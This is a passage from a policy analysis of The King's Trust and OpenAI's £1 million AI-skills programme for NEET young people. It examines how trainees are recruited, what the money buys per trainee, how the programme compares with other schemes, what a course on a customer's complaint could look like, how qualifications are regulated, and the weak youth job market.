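| Never had a job | 62% | Most have worked before |
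| Work-limiting health condition | 44% | Few report one |
| No out-of-work benefits | 44% | Nearly all come from jobcentres |
| Degree | 15% | Graduates fill a much larger share of places |

If four or five rows pointed in the same direction, it would be fairly clear that the Trust was choosing easy recruits. One row wouldn't prove it, because a course in a university city, for example, might attract many graduates without the Trust favouring them. The national figures stop at age 24, so the Trust should report trainees aged 25 to 30 separately.

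It should also record each person's situation before the first lesson. Under the official definition, anyone who has had job-related training in the past four weeks is not NEET. A jobless trainee could therefore stop being NEET by attending the course, and a form she filled in halfway through would not show that she was NEET when she started.

A quota is the simplest protection. The Trust could reserve 60% of places, or 15,000, for economically inactive people, which is close to their share of young people outside education and work nationally. A quota can leave places empty if recruitment is slow, so the Trust might release unused ones late in each term. It can also encourage advisers to classify applicants in whatever way fills the places. The official definition of unemployment requires a person to have looked for work in the past four weeks, so someone who sent one application last month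 could count as unemployed or inactive depending on how an adviser words the question. A quota based on how long ago a person last worked or studied would be harder to manipulate.

A weighted target gives staff more credit for harder recruits. On the same national rates, 75% of people who have been NEET for over a year are still NEET a year later, compared with 35% of those who have been NEET for less time. The ratio is a little over two to one, so a long-term recruit could count as two. A centre with a target of 100 could then meet it with 40 long-term recruits and 20 recent ones.

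Across the whole programme, the same mix would reach a weighted total of 25,000 with only 15,000 people. The partners might not want to announce the lower number, so they could keep 25,000 people as the public goal and use the weighted target to judge individual centres. Credit should also depend partly on people finishing. Otherwise, a centre could earn two points for signing up someone who has not left home for a year, then make no effort to follow up when she misses the second lesson.

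## What £1 million can pay for

OpenAI's gift comes to £40 for each of the 25,000 places. The wider programme has other funders and the Trust can add its own money, so the full cost of a place may be much higher.

The Trust normally spends far more than £40 per person. The King's Trust Group's *Impact Report 2024/25* (2025) gives a total of 91,000 young people supported worldwide. The Group's accounts put 24,000 of them outside the UK, which leaves about 67,000 in the UK. The Trust spent £62.97 million that year, according to the Charity Commission, or roughly £940 for each young person in the UK.

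That average includes fundraising and office costs, and most of the young people were pupils on Achieve, which is probably one of the cheaper programmes per head. Team, the 12-week course, must cost more. If a tutor costs £25 an hour and teaches 12 people for Team's minimum of 420 hours, the tutor's time alone costs £875 per trainee.

### Google.org's grant

Lake took the £1.2 million figure for Google.org's grant to the Trust from AI Magazine, a trade publication. It is unclear what the grant pays for, whom it covers or whether it supports any of the same places as OpenAI's gift.

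If both grants support the same 25,000 people, they provide £88 per person. If Google.org's money is for other trainees, such as school pupils, the figure stays at £40. Google.org might also be paying for lesson materials that all the trainees will use, which would leave more of OpenAI's money for tutors.

The £1.2 million grant to the Trust does not seem to come from AI Works for Britain, the training campaign Google launched in March 2026. Google put the campaign's grants at nearly £2 million, and £1.1 million of that appears to have gone to another charity, Good Things Foundation, which would leave less than £0.9 million. The Trust could settle the question by publishing a list of its AI funders and the number of places each one supports.

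### How other programmes compare

National Grid, the energy network company, will fund a programme of training, qualifications and mentoring for the same priority group, NEET young people, over five years from 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *National Grid backs PM's education reforms with new £5 million jobs programme* (2026). The programme's target is also an upper limit, of 1,000 people a year.

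Good Things Foundation, which helps people get online, runs the programme closest in subject to the Trust's. In *Good Things secures £1.1 Million from Google.org to equip UK Workers* (2026), the foundation promises that at least 11,250 low-skilled workers will complete a Google AI certificate by January 2028. This promise is stricter than the Trust's because it sets a minimum and counts only people who finish. About 30 community organisations will teach the course, each to roughly 375 learners. The learners will be in work or between jobs, so they should be easier to find and keep than people who have never worked.

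In Barnsley, South Yorkshire, four AI training projects are sharing just over £800,000 of government money. One project will train 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. Another will train 100 residents, including young people and women returning to work, and a third will help 20 small businesses. The fourth will take taster sessions to care staff and the public. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI skills* (2026) gives no total number of trainees.

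Applicants could ask for £100,000 to £350,000 each, according to the grant notice, *Barnsley AI Upskilling Fund*. If the awards stayed within that range, the project for 140 people has £714 to £2,500 per person. The fund exists partly because officials thought free national courses might not be enough for people who are harder to reach, a problem the Trust also faces.

Two other government schemes show how wide the range is. TechYouth offers school pupils a chance to learn about technology and get training, Futurescot reported in *PM launches national AI skills drive to underpin new industrial strategy*. A Yorkshire scheme, described in the University of Huddersfield's *AI-Ready Yorkshire to connect small businesses with University AI expertise*, gives students and graduates placements and traineeships on AI projects.

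| Programme | Money | People | Sum per person | What each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechYouth | £24 million | 1 million | £24 | Technology lessons and careers activities at school |
| The King's Trust and OpenAI | £1 million | Up to 25,000 | £40 | AI skills training, details not yet published |
| Good Things Foundation | £1.1 million | At least 11,250 | About £98 | A certificate course with local support |
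| Barnsley, project at six firms | £100,000 to £350,000 | 140 | £714 to £2,500 | AI training built around their employer's documents |
| National Grid | £5 million | 5,000 | £1,000 | Training, qualifications and mentoring |
| AI-Ready Yorkshire | About £300,000 | At least 60 | Up to £5,000 | A placement or traineeship |

£1 million would pay to train about 10,200 people at Good Things Foundation's rate, or 1,000 at National Grid's. All the figures come from plans or announcements, and some of these programmes may also have other funders, so the table compares what funders promised rather than what the training cost.

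A programme can be good even if it spends little per person. *Google launches the London AI Campus* (Weinstein, 2024) announced an £865,000 grant for AI literacy that was meant to reach 250,000 more students by training their teachers. That is about £3.50 per student, but the schools already paid for the teachers and classrooms. Most NEET young people have no similar institution to provide these, so the Trust has to provide the room and the tutor or find someone else who will.

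### What £40 buys

How much training £40 can pay for depends mainly on how much staff time each trainee needs. The sums below assume that an hour of a tutor's or youth worker's time costs £25, including the employer's costs, and that trainees learn in groups of 12. The Trust's own figures may be higher or lower.

The cheapest option is an online course with light support. The Trust would not need to write the lessons, because free ones already exist. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) describes a government programme of free AI courses that give people a virtual badge when they finish. In Northern Ireland, the Trust already directs young people to EY's online course. The £40 per trainee could then pay for an hour of staff time, made up of a 20-minute welcome call and four ten-minute check-ins, plus £15 of mobile data. A confident trainee with a laptop might manage well on this, but staff could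 spend the whole hour trying to reach someone who doesn't answer calls from unknown numbers, before that person has opened the first lesson.

A half-day workshop would also just about fit. Suppose it takes five paid hours from a tutor and four from a youth worker, including preparation, and the room costs £100. With £8 a head for lunch and the bus, it would cost about £35 each for a group of 12, or almost £49 each if only eight people turn up.

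One-to-one coaching uses up the money fastest. If half of a coach's paid time goes on travel, notes and missed appointments, £40 pays for 48 minutes of conversation. That might be long enough to draft a CV with a chatbot and correct any false details. A trainee who had already attended the workshop would have only £5 left, enough for about six minutes.

None of these options includes the cost of recruitment, insurance or checking results. If those took 15% of the donation, £34 would be left for each trainee, and even the full workshop would be slightly over budget.

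The money would go much further on a course that already has funding, because the existing budget would cover the room and the youth worker. For a group of 12 on Get Into, the Trust's training for particular sectors, £40 each makes £480, which pays for about 19 hours of a tutor's time. If the tutor spends half an hour preparing for every hour of teaching, the group could have a two-hour AI lesson every week for six weeks. This looks like the best use of £40 a head, but the Trust would have helped most of these trainees anyway.

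### Many short places or fewer long ones

The Trust could also train fewer people and spend more on each. This table shows roughly what OpenAI's donation could buy for three numbers of trainees, at the rates assumed above.

| Trainees | Donation each | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | £40 | One half-day workshop |
| 5,000 | £200 | Five half-day workshops and an hour of staff time for individual help |
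| 1,000 | £1,000 | Three months with a support worker, 12 half-day workshops and about £250 for other costs |

The bottom row is based on a support worker who costs £40,000 a year and looks after 30 trainees at a time, which comes to £333 per trainee for three months. Giving all 25,000 people this support would cost about £8.3 million, excluding teaching. The £250 for other costs could go towards childcare or a borrowed laptop, but at £12 an hour it would cover less than three days' wages on a paid placement.

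Longer courses are an appealing option for people who have never worked or have been out of education for years. A three-hour workshop can teach someone to check a chatbot's answer, but it can't do much about a fear of crowded rooms or a lack of childcare.

The case for short places is partly that they reach more people. If one in 100 of 25,000 workshop trainees got a job because of the workshop, that would be 250 jobs. To match that, a programme with 1,000 long places would have to get one trainee in four into a job they would not otherwise have had, which is a very demanding standard. But if the workshop made the difference for only one person in 1,000, it would produce 25 jobs, and the long course could match that with one trainee in 40. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether short courses lead to jobs at all.

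Short courses also spread fixed costs over more trainees. If designing the course cost £100,000, that would be £4 each for 25,000 trainees but £100 each for 1,000. OpenAI's free expertise could save the Trust some of this expense, which might be worth more per trainee to a small programme than to a large one.

The Trust could spend more on people who need more help. For example, it could spend £10 each on 20,000 people who take an online course with a few reminders, £100 each on 4,000 who attend two workshops and get some individual help, and £400 each on 1,000 who need a support worker for three months. This would cost £1 million and reach 25,000 people. Staff could move trainees to a higher level of support when they got stuck, instead of guessing on the first day who would need it.

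A mixed programme like this seems better than 25,000 identical workshops, provided the Trust publishes the number of people at each level. Otherwise readers could assume that all 25,000 had support workers, when four in five had taken an online course. The Trust would also have to protect the £400 places, because a manager short of money could replace one with 40 online places.

### Cost per trainee, per completer and per job

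The calculations so far divide the donation by the number of people who start. Poor recruitment would therefore make the funding per person look more generous. If only 9,000 people joined, for example, it would come to £111 each.

The Trust also has to avoid counting the same trainee twice. The 18 months span three of its financial years, and someone who starts in March and finishes in May could appear in two annual totals. The King's Trust Group reported that 28,707 of the 101,772 young people it supported in 2025/26 had continued from the year before. Adding up the annual figures for the AI programme could therefore make it look larger and cheaper per person than it was.

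Not everyone who starts will finish. If 30% did, the donation would work out at £133 for each of the 7,500 completers. Good Things Foundation's £98 is also per completer, so the fair comparison is with £133 rather than the £40 per trainee. About 41% of the Trust's trainees would have to finish for the two programmes to cost their funders the same per completer.

The figure rises again if the aim is to get people into work. An additional job is one that a trainee would not have had without the programme, and estimating how many there are takes a comparison with similar people who did not take the course. These are the sums for a full programme of 25,000 people:

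| What is counted | Illustrative rate | Number | Donation for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who start | All places filled | 25,000 | £40 |
| Completers | 30% of those who start | 7,500 | £133 |
| Additional jobs, higher rate | One in 20 of those who start | 1,250 | £800 |
| Additional jobs, lower rate | One in 100 of those who start | 250 | £4,000 |

The rates are illustrations, not forecasts. Even at the lower rate, £4,000 for each additional job could be good value, since a young person who stays in work may earn that much in a few months. It would be much worse value if the trainee left after three weeks.

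The table also excludes money from other funders and the Trust. If that money brought total spending to £200 per place, each additional job would cost £20,000 at the lower rate and £4,000 at the higher one. OpenAI could accurately report the table's smaller figures for its own donation, but a government considering copying the programme would need the larger ones.

A small contract in Barnsley shows how much the cost of training differs when measured per person supported or per person in work afterwards. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, lists a £50,000 agreement with a company called Visualised IT to teach creative and digital skills to unemployed people. The notice gives figures of 26 people supported and six in work afterwards. That is £1,923 per person supported, or £8,333 per person in work. The cost per additional job would be higher if any of the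 six would have found work without the course.

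## Choosing what to teach and certifying it

"AI skills for work" is too broad to teach as it stands. A shop assistant and a care worker use AI for different tasks, and some jobs barely involve it. After the Trust's consultation, its course team will have to turn the answers into lessons that a tutor can run and an assessor can mark.

### From jobs to lessons

The team could start with the jobs its trainees are most likely to get. Retail and hospitality have traditionally given huge numbers of young people their first job, as Fiona Kendrick wrote on the blog of Skills England, the government's skills agency. A team member could spend a day with a shop assistant, list the assistant's tasks, and note those where the shop uses AI or soon might. Each of those tasks then needs an outcome that an assessor can easily test, such as "finds the false statement in a draft by comparing it with the shop's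 policy", rather than one that is hard to test, such as "understands the limits of AI".

| Task in a shop | Where AI may come in | Outcome to test |
|---|---|---|
| Answering complaints | A chatbot drafts the reply | Corrects anything that conflicts with the shop's policy |
| Planning shifts | A tool proposes a rota | Notices that the rota has someone working on her day off |
| Reordering stock | An AI agent places the order | Sets a spending limit and checks the order before it goes |
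| Calming an angry customer at the till | AI is little help | Deals with the customer in person and calls a supervisor if necessary |

The team should talk to junior staff as well as managers. Slater (2026) writes in *AI skills at work*, another Skills England post, that people in many organisations learn to use AI informally, by trial and error. Managers may therefore not know which tasks their staff already give to a chatbot. In research on young workers in trades, technical jobs and services, Pearson (2026) also warned that employers are adopting AI faster than education and training can keep up. Pearson sells qualifications, so it benefits if employers believe in a skills gap, but Slater makes much the same point without that interest.

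A ready-made checklist exists in Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). It lists six skills:

- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using AI tools for routine tasks
- using simple software that automates tasks
- adjusting how a tool works to get better results
- understanding the risks of using AI
- analysing information with AI tools, which includes checking their output for errors

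The Trust would be sensible to cover all six, because training providers already design courses around them. But the benchmark was written for England and is very brief. It mentions privacy only as a setting that users can adjust and does not mention AI agents, so the Trust would need to add to it.

### What trainees should be able to do

A clear instruction gives an AI tool what a new colleague would need, such as the facts, the purpose of the task and who will read the result. Trainees can practise by improving a vague request like "write to the customer". Learning to attach the right document will probably help them more than learning clever phrases.

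Checking output means comparing it with something reliable, such as a price list or the original email, rather than asking the chatbot whether it is sure. In September, NCFE (2026), an organisation that designs and awards qualifications, published a specification for two Level 2 qualifications in AI for the workplace. Learners have to know that AI tools tend to guess and can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. They also have to know that they can accept, reject or edit an AI output, check it further, or pass it to someone more senior.

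NCFE warns that an AI tool may store what users enter, let people review it, or process it outside the organisation. To protect personal data, a trainee should ask which tools the employer has approved and be able to remove details the tool does not need before typing an instruction.

Agents need closer supervision than chatbots because they act on a user's behalf. A shop assistant can correct a chatbot's bad draft before sending it, but if an agent orders 400 umbrellas instead of 40, the shop may have paid before anyone notices. Trainees should learn to decide beforehand what an agent may do alone, when it must ask for approval, and how to stop it. Afterwards they should check the order itself, not just the agent's summary. NCFE expects learners to define agentic AI, but none of its assessment criteria requires them to supervise an agent. The Trust could fill this gap by having trainees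 supervise one in a pretend shop with pretend money.

Knowing when not to use AI is partly common sense. If a customer asks whether a cake contains nuts, a café worker should read the label. A two-line reply is often quicker to write by hand, and some employers forbid AI for certain tasks. An assessor could give trainees five tasks and ask which ones they would do without AI, and why.

### A lesson on a customer's complaint

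This invented two-hour lesson covers all five of those skills. Each trainee plays an assistant in a clothes shop and receives a customer's email, the shop's returns policy and an AI-drafted reply. The tutor gives everyone the same draft because a live chatbot might not make any mistakes for them to find.

The customer, Ms Harris, bought a coat in the shop for £65 on 3 October. It isn't faulty, but it doesn't fit. She emailed on 30 October to ask for a refund, and nobody replied. On 12 November she writes again, annoyed. She includes her address and phone number, and mentions that she is recovering from an operation.

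The shop refunds unwanted items for 30 days after purchase. From day 31 to day 60, it offers an exchange or a gift card. Only a supervisor can make an exception. The AI draft reads:

> Dear Ms Harris, I'm very sorry that we didn't answer your first email. You can return unwanted items for a full refund within 60 days, so you are well within the limit. I have refunded £65 to your card, and it should arrive within five working days.

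Trainees spend the first 20 minutes removing personal details from the email and writing their own instruction for an AI tool. A good instruction includes the policy and the dates, asks for a short apology, and tells the tool not to promise anything the policy doesn't allow.

They then have half an hour to check the prepared draft. They underline each factual statement and look for evidence to support it. The planted error is the 60-day refund, since the policy allows only 30 days. The draft also says the assistant has made a refund, but nobody has made one.

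The next half hour is about what to tell Ms Harris. She is on day 40, so the policy entitles her to an exchange or a gift card. But she first wrote on day 27, when she could still have had a refund, and the shop failed to reply. A flat refusal would follow the policy and still treat her badly. The assistant has no authority to promise a refund either, so a supervisor has to decide. A good reply might be:

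> Dear Ms Harris, I'm sorry that we didn't answer your email of 30 October. Our refund period is 30 days, so today I can offer you an exchange or a £65 gift card. Because you first wrote to us in time for a refund, I am asking my supervisor whether we can still give you one. I will write again by Monday.

For 20 minutes, trainees write rules for the tool as if it were an agent that could issue refunds itself. In the last 20 minutes, each trainee checks three short drafts alone without knowing how many contain errors. At least one draft should be correct, because otherwise someone who distrusted everything would get full marks.

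| Skill | Achieved | Not yet achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data | Removes the address, phone number and mention of the operation | Leaves any of them in |
| Giving instructions | Supplies the policy and dates and describes the reply needed | Asks only for "a nice reply" |
| Checking the draft | Finds both false statements and points to the evidence | Misses either one |
| Knowing when not to use AI | Leaves the decision about an exception to the supervisor | Lets the AI tool decide, or promises or refuses a refund without asking |
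| Supervising an agent | Requires approval before any refund goes out | Allows refunds without approval |
| Checking alone | Corrects the errors and leaves sound statements alone | Misses an error or "corrects" a true statement |

Trainees should have to pass every row, because a friendly letter that promises the wrong refund could still cost the shop £65. Anyone who fails could try again with a different case. Assessors should ignore spelling and let trainees who struggle with writing explain their corrections aloud. NCFE accepts records of such discussions as evidence for its own qualifications.

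### Using AI to apply for jobs

Trainees without a job may have a more immediate use for AI in looking for one. The Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026) describes two schemes in Barnsley that the government announced in August. One helps people apply for jobs, and the other trains them for jobs that involve AI.

The Getting Job Ready with AI pilot was due to start in September for jobseekers referred by Jobcentre Plus. They can learn to use AI to search for suitable roles, adapt their CVs and cover letters, and prepare for interviews. The pilot is for people already comfortable with everyday technology, so a young person who has only used a phone for messages might need more basic training first.

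The AI Career Launchpad, which is run with Barnsley College and costs over £400,000, is more ambitious. It offers people of any age six months of training linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship, plus paid placements with employers. Level 4 is roughly the standard of the first year of a degree, so the Launchpad would be a big step for someone who left school without GCSEs. When the programme ends, the government plans to make its curriculum free for other training providers. The Trust could then reuse the exercises that suit beginners.

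Applying for jobs looks like the better starting point for most of the Trust's trainees, because it gives them something useful on the first day. It also involves the same skills as the complaint lesson. If a chatbot adds "experienced with tills" to the CV of a trainee who has never used one, she needs to notice before an interviewer asks about it. The course should then cover using AI at work, because someone who can use it to get an interview may still be unable to use it safely in the job.

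### Whether short courses change what people can do

Recent studies give some grounds for optimism about short AI training, but they measure different things. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) is the most relevant to the complaint lesson, because its researchers observed what pupils did with a chatbot. Some classes at a French middle school attended a brief workshop on AI and others did not, and all the pupils then used a chatbot to solve science problems. Pupils who had attended the workshop managed their use of the chatbot better. The school's timetable determined which classes took part, so some of the difference could come from the classes themselves.

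A small American study found that people can do well on a course's own quizzes without improving on a broader test. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed trainees on a robotics programme. The first group had 13 people, from the Navy and local community colleges. Trainees' scores rose on quizzes after each unit, and the rise in the second group was statistically significant (p = 0.0002). Their scores on two general tests of AI literacy did not improve significantly (p = 0.165 and p = 0.28). With so few people, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but it suggests that the Trust should test trainees on tasks they have not practised in class.

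The Trust could more easily ask people to rate themselves, but it would learn less. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) recruited 313 American adults online and had some of them act out the steps developers use to train a language model. Those people rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the comparison group. The difference is moderate, a little over half the usual spread between individuals. Those who did the exercise felt more capable, but someone can feel more capable and still approve the false refund. Satisfaction surveys are even weaker evidence of skill, though they can show that a room was too cold or a tutor went too fast.

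Evaluators can also easily mistake the benefit of a tool for the benefit of training. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group had an AI assistant and a brief tutorial and the other had neither, so any difference between the groups would combine the effects of the assistant and the tutorial. To test a lesson, the Trust would need to give both groups the same tool and teach only one group to use it.

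*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a test design that the Trust could borrow. The researchers planned a short self-directed course, lasting three working days for instance, with tests before and after it that overlap but are not identical, and a record of who drops out. For the Trust, the first test could use a complaint about a coat and the second a complaint about a late delivery.

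French schoolchildren and paid online volunteers may learn quite differently from a 20-year-old who has been out of education for three years. The existing evidence justifies trying a short course, but not assuming that everyone who finishes it has learned the skills.

### OpenAI's courses and certificates

The Trust could use OpenAI's existing short courses. OpenAI Academy lists 14, all free to anyone with a ChatGPT account. AI Foundations takes 60 to 75 minutes and covers prompts, context and responsible use. The next two courses, on repeatable tasks and on supervising agents, take up to 90 minutes each.

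Each course ends with a test of 10 to 20 questions drawn from a bank of 50. Learners who score at least 80% earn a digital badge, and those who fail can try again with a different selection of questions. Learners who pass all three introductory courses, which take about four hours in total, also earn a certificate of completion. OpenAI states that neither the badges nor these certificates are certifications.

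The courses are convenient, but 13 of the 14 focus on an OpenAI product. Organisations also can't yet copy them into their own learning systems, so trainees would need ChatGPT accounts. The Trust could use AI Foundations as homework and spend class time checking real documents, preferably with more than one company's tools.

OpenAI's certifications are a separate scheme. OpenAI launched them in December 2025 with a course also called AI Foundations, and said people who completed it would earn a certification of "job-ready AI skills" (OpenAI, 2025). Walmart and Accenture were among the first employers to try it. The full OpenAI Certification requires further courses and a practical project. The company wants to certify 10 million Americans by 2030.

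A young jobseeker in Britain is unlikely to get one of these certifications on their own. Learners take the courses through an app that, according to OpenAI, is available only by invitation to organisations with business or education accounts. The Trust could ask for an invitation. Because the two schemes share a course name, an employer who sees "OpenAI AI Foundations" on a CV should ask which credential the applicant has.

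The UK government says its AI Skills Boost badge is open to every adult in the country. To earn it, a person must complete a course that covers all six benchmark skills.

### How a regulated qualification differs

None of these badges is a regulated qualification, meaning one with a stated level and size that an official regulator oversees. *Qualification awarding bodies in the United Kingdom* lists a separate regulator for each UK nation: Ofqual in England, Qualifications Wales, Qualifications Scotland, and the Council for the Curriculum, Examinations and Assessment in Northern Ireland. A UK-wide programme may therefore need approval from more than one regulator.

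A qualification's level indicates its difficulty. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, Level 2 is equivalent to a good GCSE pass, Level 1 is equivalent to a lower GCSE grade, and entry level is below both. Scotland numbers its levels differently, and its level 5 is roughly equivalent to Level 2 elsewhere.

Guided learning hours are the hours of taught or supervised study a qualification is expected to need. Total qualification time adds the hours learners spend working alone. NCFE's smaller AI qualification, the Award, has 60 guided hours and 80 in total, while its Certificate has 100 and 130. The table compares both qualifications with the badges.

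| Credential | Expected time | Assessment | Regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Academy badge | 30 minutes to 3 hours | 10 to 20 questions, with a pass mark of 80% | No |
| AI Skills Boost badge | Depends on the course | Completing a course that covers six skills | No |
| NCFE Level 2 Award | 80 hours | Portfolio of work on four units | Yes |
| NCFE Level 2 Certificate | 130 hours | Portfolio of work on six units | Yes |

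For NCFE's qualifications, staff at the college or charity mark the portfolio, and NCFE checks the standard of their marking. Assessors must watch learners perform practical skills, ideally at work or in a realistic simulation of a workplace. Watching learners this way gives much better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice test.

Even so, an employer should look at what a regulated qualification covers. NCFE's unit on human oversight, in which learners assess an AI output and decide what to do next, is compulsory for the Certificate but is not part of the Award. The Award does cover accountability and how to raise concerns. But even the shortest syllabus for shop assistants should include checking a draft, and leave out something else if time is short.

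Cost is another obstacle. NCFE charges £36 to register and certify each learner for the Award. Fees for 25,000 people would total £900,000, or 90% of OpenAI's gift, before any spending on teaching. A single unit would be more realistic for many trainees. NCFE expects a unit of the Award to take 15 guided hours and, for a fee, will certify people who complete only part of the qualification.

### Whether the Trust can award its own

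The Trust awards its own qualifications, so it does not have to buy one from NCFE. The King's Trust's *Achieve Programme* describes two: Developing Resilience, a small Level 1 award, and Personal Development and Employability Skills, which comes in four sizes and three levels, up to Level 2. Both are available across the UK. Qualifications Wales has also approved the Trust to award new qualifications for 14- to 16-year-olds from September 2027, according to The King's Trust's *Empowering young people across Wales with the new Skills Suite*.

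OpenAI wrote that the Trust would launch the AI qualifications, so they may well be the Trust's own. A job description from May, The King's Trust's *Qualifications & Apprenticeship Development Manager* (2026), gives an idea of the work involved. The Trust's team writes a specification of what learners must know and do, decides how to assess it, and prepares sample assessments. It then submits the materials to the regulators and answers their questions. Later it studies how learners performed and compares the standard with that of similar qualifications.

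Ofqual, the regulator in England, keeps a public register of qualifications that meet the requirements and continues to monitor them, according to Qualifi, another awarding organisation. Employers could look up the Trust's AI qualification in the register.

Approval for public funding is a separate decision. One AI qualification gained approval for locally managed budgets in October 2025, according to the Department for Education's *SIAS Level 2 Award in Applying Artificial Intelligence in Business*. That approval runs until 31 July 2027, as does the one for the Trust's own Level 2 employability certificate, according to the department's *King's Trust Level 2 Certificate in Personal Development and Employability Skills*. Unless officials renew such approvals, public funding could end ten months before the partnership does.

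Designing its own qualification would let the Trust keep it short, suit it to people who have been out of education, and avoid NCFE's fee. But the Trust would be teaching the course, awarding the certificates and perhaps reporting their number as a success, which would give it a reason to mark generously. The Trust could reassure employers by asking assessors from another organisation to re-mark a sample of portfolios and by publishing how often their marks differed from the Trust's.

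The quickest solution may be to add a 15-hour AI unit to the employability qualification, then offer a longer AI award to trainees who want one. Six weekly two-hour lessons would cover 12 of the 15 hours. Regulators might still need to approve the new unit, but the Trust would not have to build everything else from scratch.

### What a small qualification is worth

An AI certificate may help applicants get interviews. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports a hiring experiment in which recruiters were more likely to invite applicants who had AI skills on their profiles. The predicted chance of an invitation was 62% for applicants with a company certificate, only slightly higher than for those who just said they had AI skills. The skills could also make up for some common disadvantages in the job market, which is encouraging for the Trust's trainees.

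The benefit varied by job. Among recruiters assessing graphic designers, 49.0% were positive about AI skills and 43.8% were negative. A manager hiring for a warehouse might not care about them. A certificate had only a small advantage over an applicant's own claim, which suggests that many recruiters reward the mention of AI without knowing much about the certificate. If so, the benefit of mentioning AI could shrink as more applicants do it.

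The effect on earnings is much less clear. OpenAI cites research that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without, but many of those workers probably also have degrees or years of experience, so it would be wrong to expect a 60-hour award to raise a shop assistant's pay by anything like that much. Regulated AI qualifications at this level are very new. A Level 1 award described as the UK's first appeared only in November 2024, according to IOEE's *UK's First Level 1 AI Qualification for Business* (2024), so few people have held one long enough to show how it affects their pay.

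For many trainees, the qualification may be useful mainly as something to show an employer. A portfolio with the corrected letter to Ms Harris could be more persuasive than the certificate, because a manager can see what the applicant noticed. The Trust should let trainees keep their work and practise explaining it in an interview.

### Keeping the course up to date

The Trust can prepare for changes in AI tools by putting lasting skills in the qualification and keeping examples in a separate tutor's guide. If a chatbot's menu changes, staff can replace a screenshot in the guide without asking a regulator to approve a new specification.

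| Keep in the qualification | Put in the tutor's guide |
|---|---|
| Gives a tool the facts and documents it needs | Prompts that work well in this term's tools |
| Compares a draft with a reliable source | A draft with a mistake that current tools still make |
| Removes personal data that the tool does not need | Where to find each tool's privacy settings |
| Limits what an agent can do without approval | Instructions for one company's agent |

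NCFE recommends examples from the last 12 months where possible. Year-old examples may be too old for lessons on agents, so tutors could check the guide every three months. Some of NCFE's compulsory content may also age quickly. Learners have to use four named types of prompt, including one that gives the AI a role. These techniques may matter less as tools respond better to ordinary requests.

Better tools also make it harder to teach trainees to check AI output. If every exercise contains an obvious mistake, trainees may check less carefully once a tool has written nine correct letters in a row. Tutors will need exercises with subtler errors, such as a draft that quotes the policy correctly but ignores the customer's first email.

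There is a case against a separate AI qualification. The Department for Education's Essential Digital Skills Standards, which set out the digital skills that adults need, now take account of AI. *The Essential Digital Skills Standards*, by the digital skills charity FutureDotNow, welcomes the idea that AI should be part of everyday digital ability instead of a separate technical specialism. Employers notice a stand-alone certificate more easily now, but by 2030 it could look as odd as a certificate in using email. This is another reason to start with a unit inside the employability qualification.

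*AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on 30 November that the government has announced plans for new GCSEs that look set to include data and AI, along with a broader computing GCSE. GCSE courses normally take two years, so trainees are very unlikely to hold the new qualifications before the partnership ends. In the early 2030s, though, a 19-year-old with only a short AI award could be competing with school leavers who have a GCSE in the subject.

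## Getting from the course to a job

The partnership assumes that AI skills will improve a young person's chance of getting work. For that to happen, a trainee has to learn the skills, find an employer within reach who values those skills and is hiring, and get through the application process. Even a well-taught course can fail to lead to a job if one of the later steps doesn't happen.

### What employers want from a first recruit

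The hiring experiment in which recruiters favoured applicants with AI skills is encouraging, but it measured invitations to interview rather than job offers. In the Milburn Review's interim report, the employers who gave evidence mostly raised more basic concerns about applicants' lack of workplace experience and low confidence. Several described young people who struggled to speak to customers, answer the phone or cope with pressure. One large employer had taken on a full-time social worker to support its younger staff.

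An AI certificate does little to address these problems, but an AI lesson could do more. For instance, after correcting the letter to Ms Harris, a trainee could phone the tutor, who would play an irritated Ms Harris, and explain why the refund has to wait for a supervisor. The call would take ten minutes and give the trainee practice in a skill employers find lacking.

Work experience is harder to provide in a classroom. Employers in the review's survey said a lack of it was a main barrier to young people's opportunities and a problem when hiring them, and most NEET young people have never had a job. The "work-related experience" the Trust promises may therefore matter more to an employer than the AI lessons.

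### Fewer first jobs

UK employers had 690,000 vacancies in August to October 2026, the fewest since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). That was 22,000 fewer than in May to July. Businesses with fewer than ten employees cut their vacancies by the same number, according to Denton's *Job vacancies fall to their lowest rate in 12 years* (2026). This is bad news for anyone hoping to get a job by talking to the owner of a small business, such as a café. The job market is weak but not collapsing, as unemployment across all ages fell slightly over the same period, to 4.6%.

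The total covers surgeons as well as shop assistants, so Milburn's interim report is more useful on the jobs that trainees might get. Over 20 years, the number of mid- and lower-skilled jobs fell by around 1.6 million, while higher-skilled jobs grew by around 6.3 million. Half of the young people on company payrolls work in just three sectors: retail, hospitality, and health and social care. Hospitality vacancies have roughly halved in four years, and many shops now prefer to give existing staff more hours. Care employers have plenty of vacancies, but they commonly ask for a criminal records check, mandatory training and often a driving licence.

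Youth employment has fallen partly because more young people are studying, which is harmless. But employment has also fallen among people aged 18 to 24 who are not in education, from 77% in summer 2022 to around 70%.

Apprenticeships used to be another way into work. Since 2017, large employers in England have paid a levy that they can spend on apprentices of any age, and many have used it to train their existing staff. Apprenticeship starts among people aged 16 to 24 have fallen by 35% since then, and their starts at Level 2, the usual level for beginners, have fallen by 68%. Only 4% of apprentices were NEET before they started.

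Employers mostly blame costs. In the CBI's *Tackling cost of doing business key to solving youth employment crisis*, they said higher payroll taxes and minimum wages were squeezing their recruitment budgets. Minimum wages for 18- to 20-year-olds have risen by 76% since 2019/20, against 55% for people aged 25 and over. But the Institute for Fiscal Studies found that the increases since 2024 were unlikely to have reduced youth employment significantly. Employers also pay no National Insurance for most workers under 21. Costs probably explain some of the recent weakness, but youth inactivity was rising well before the latest tax changes.

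### How far AI is to blame

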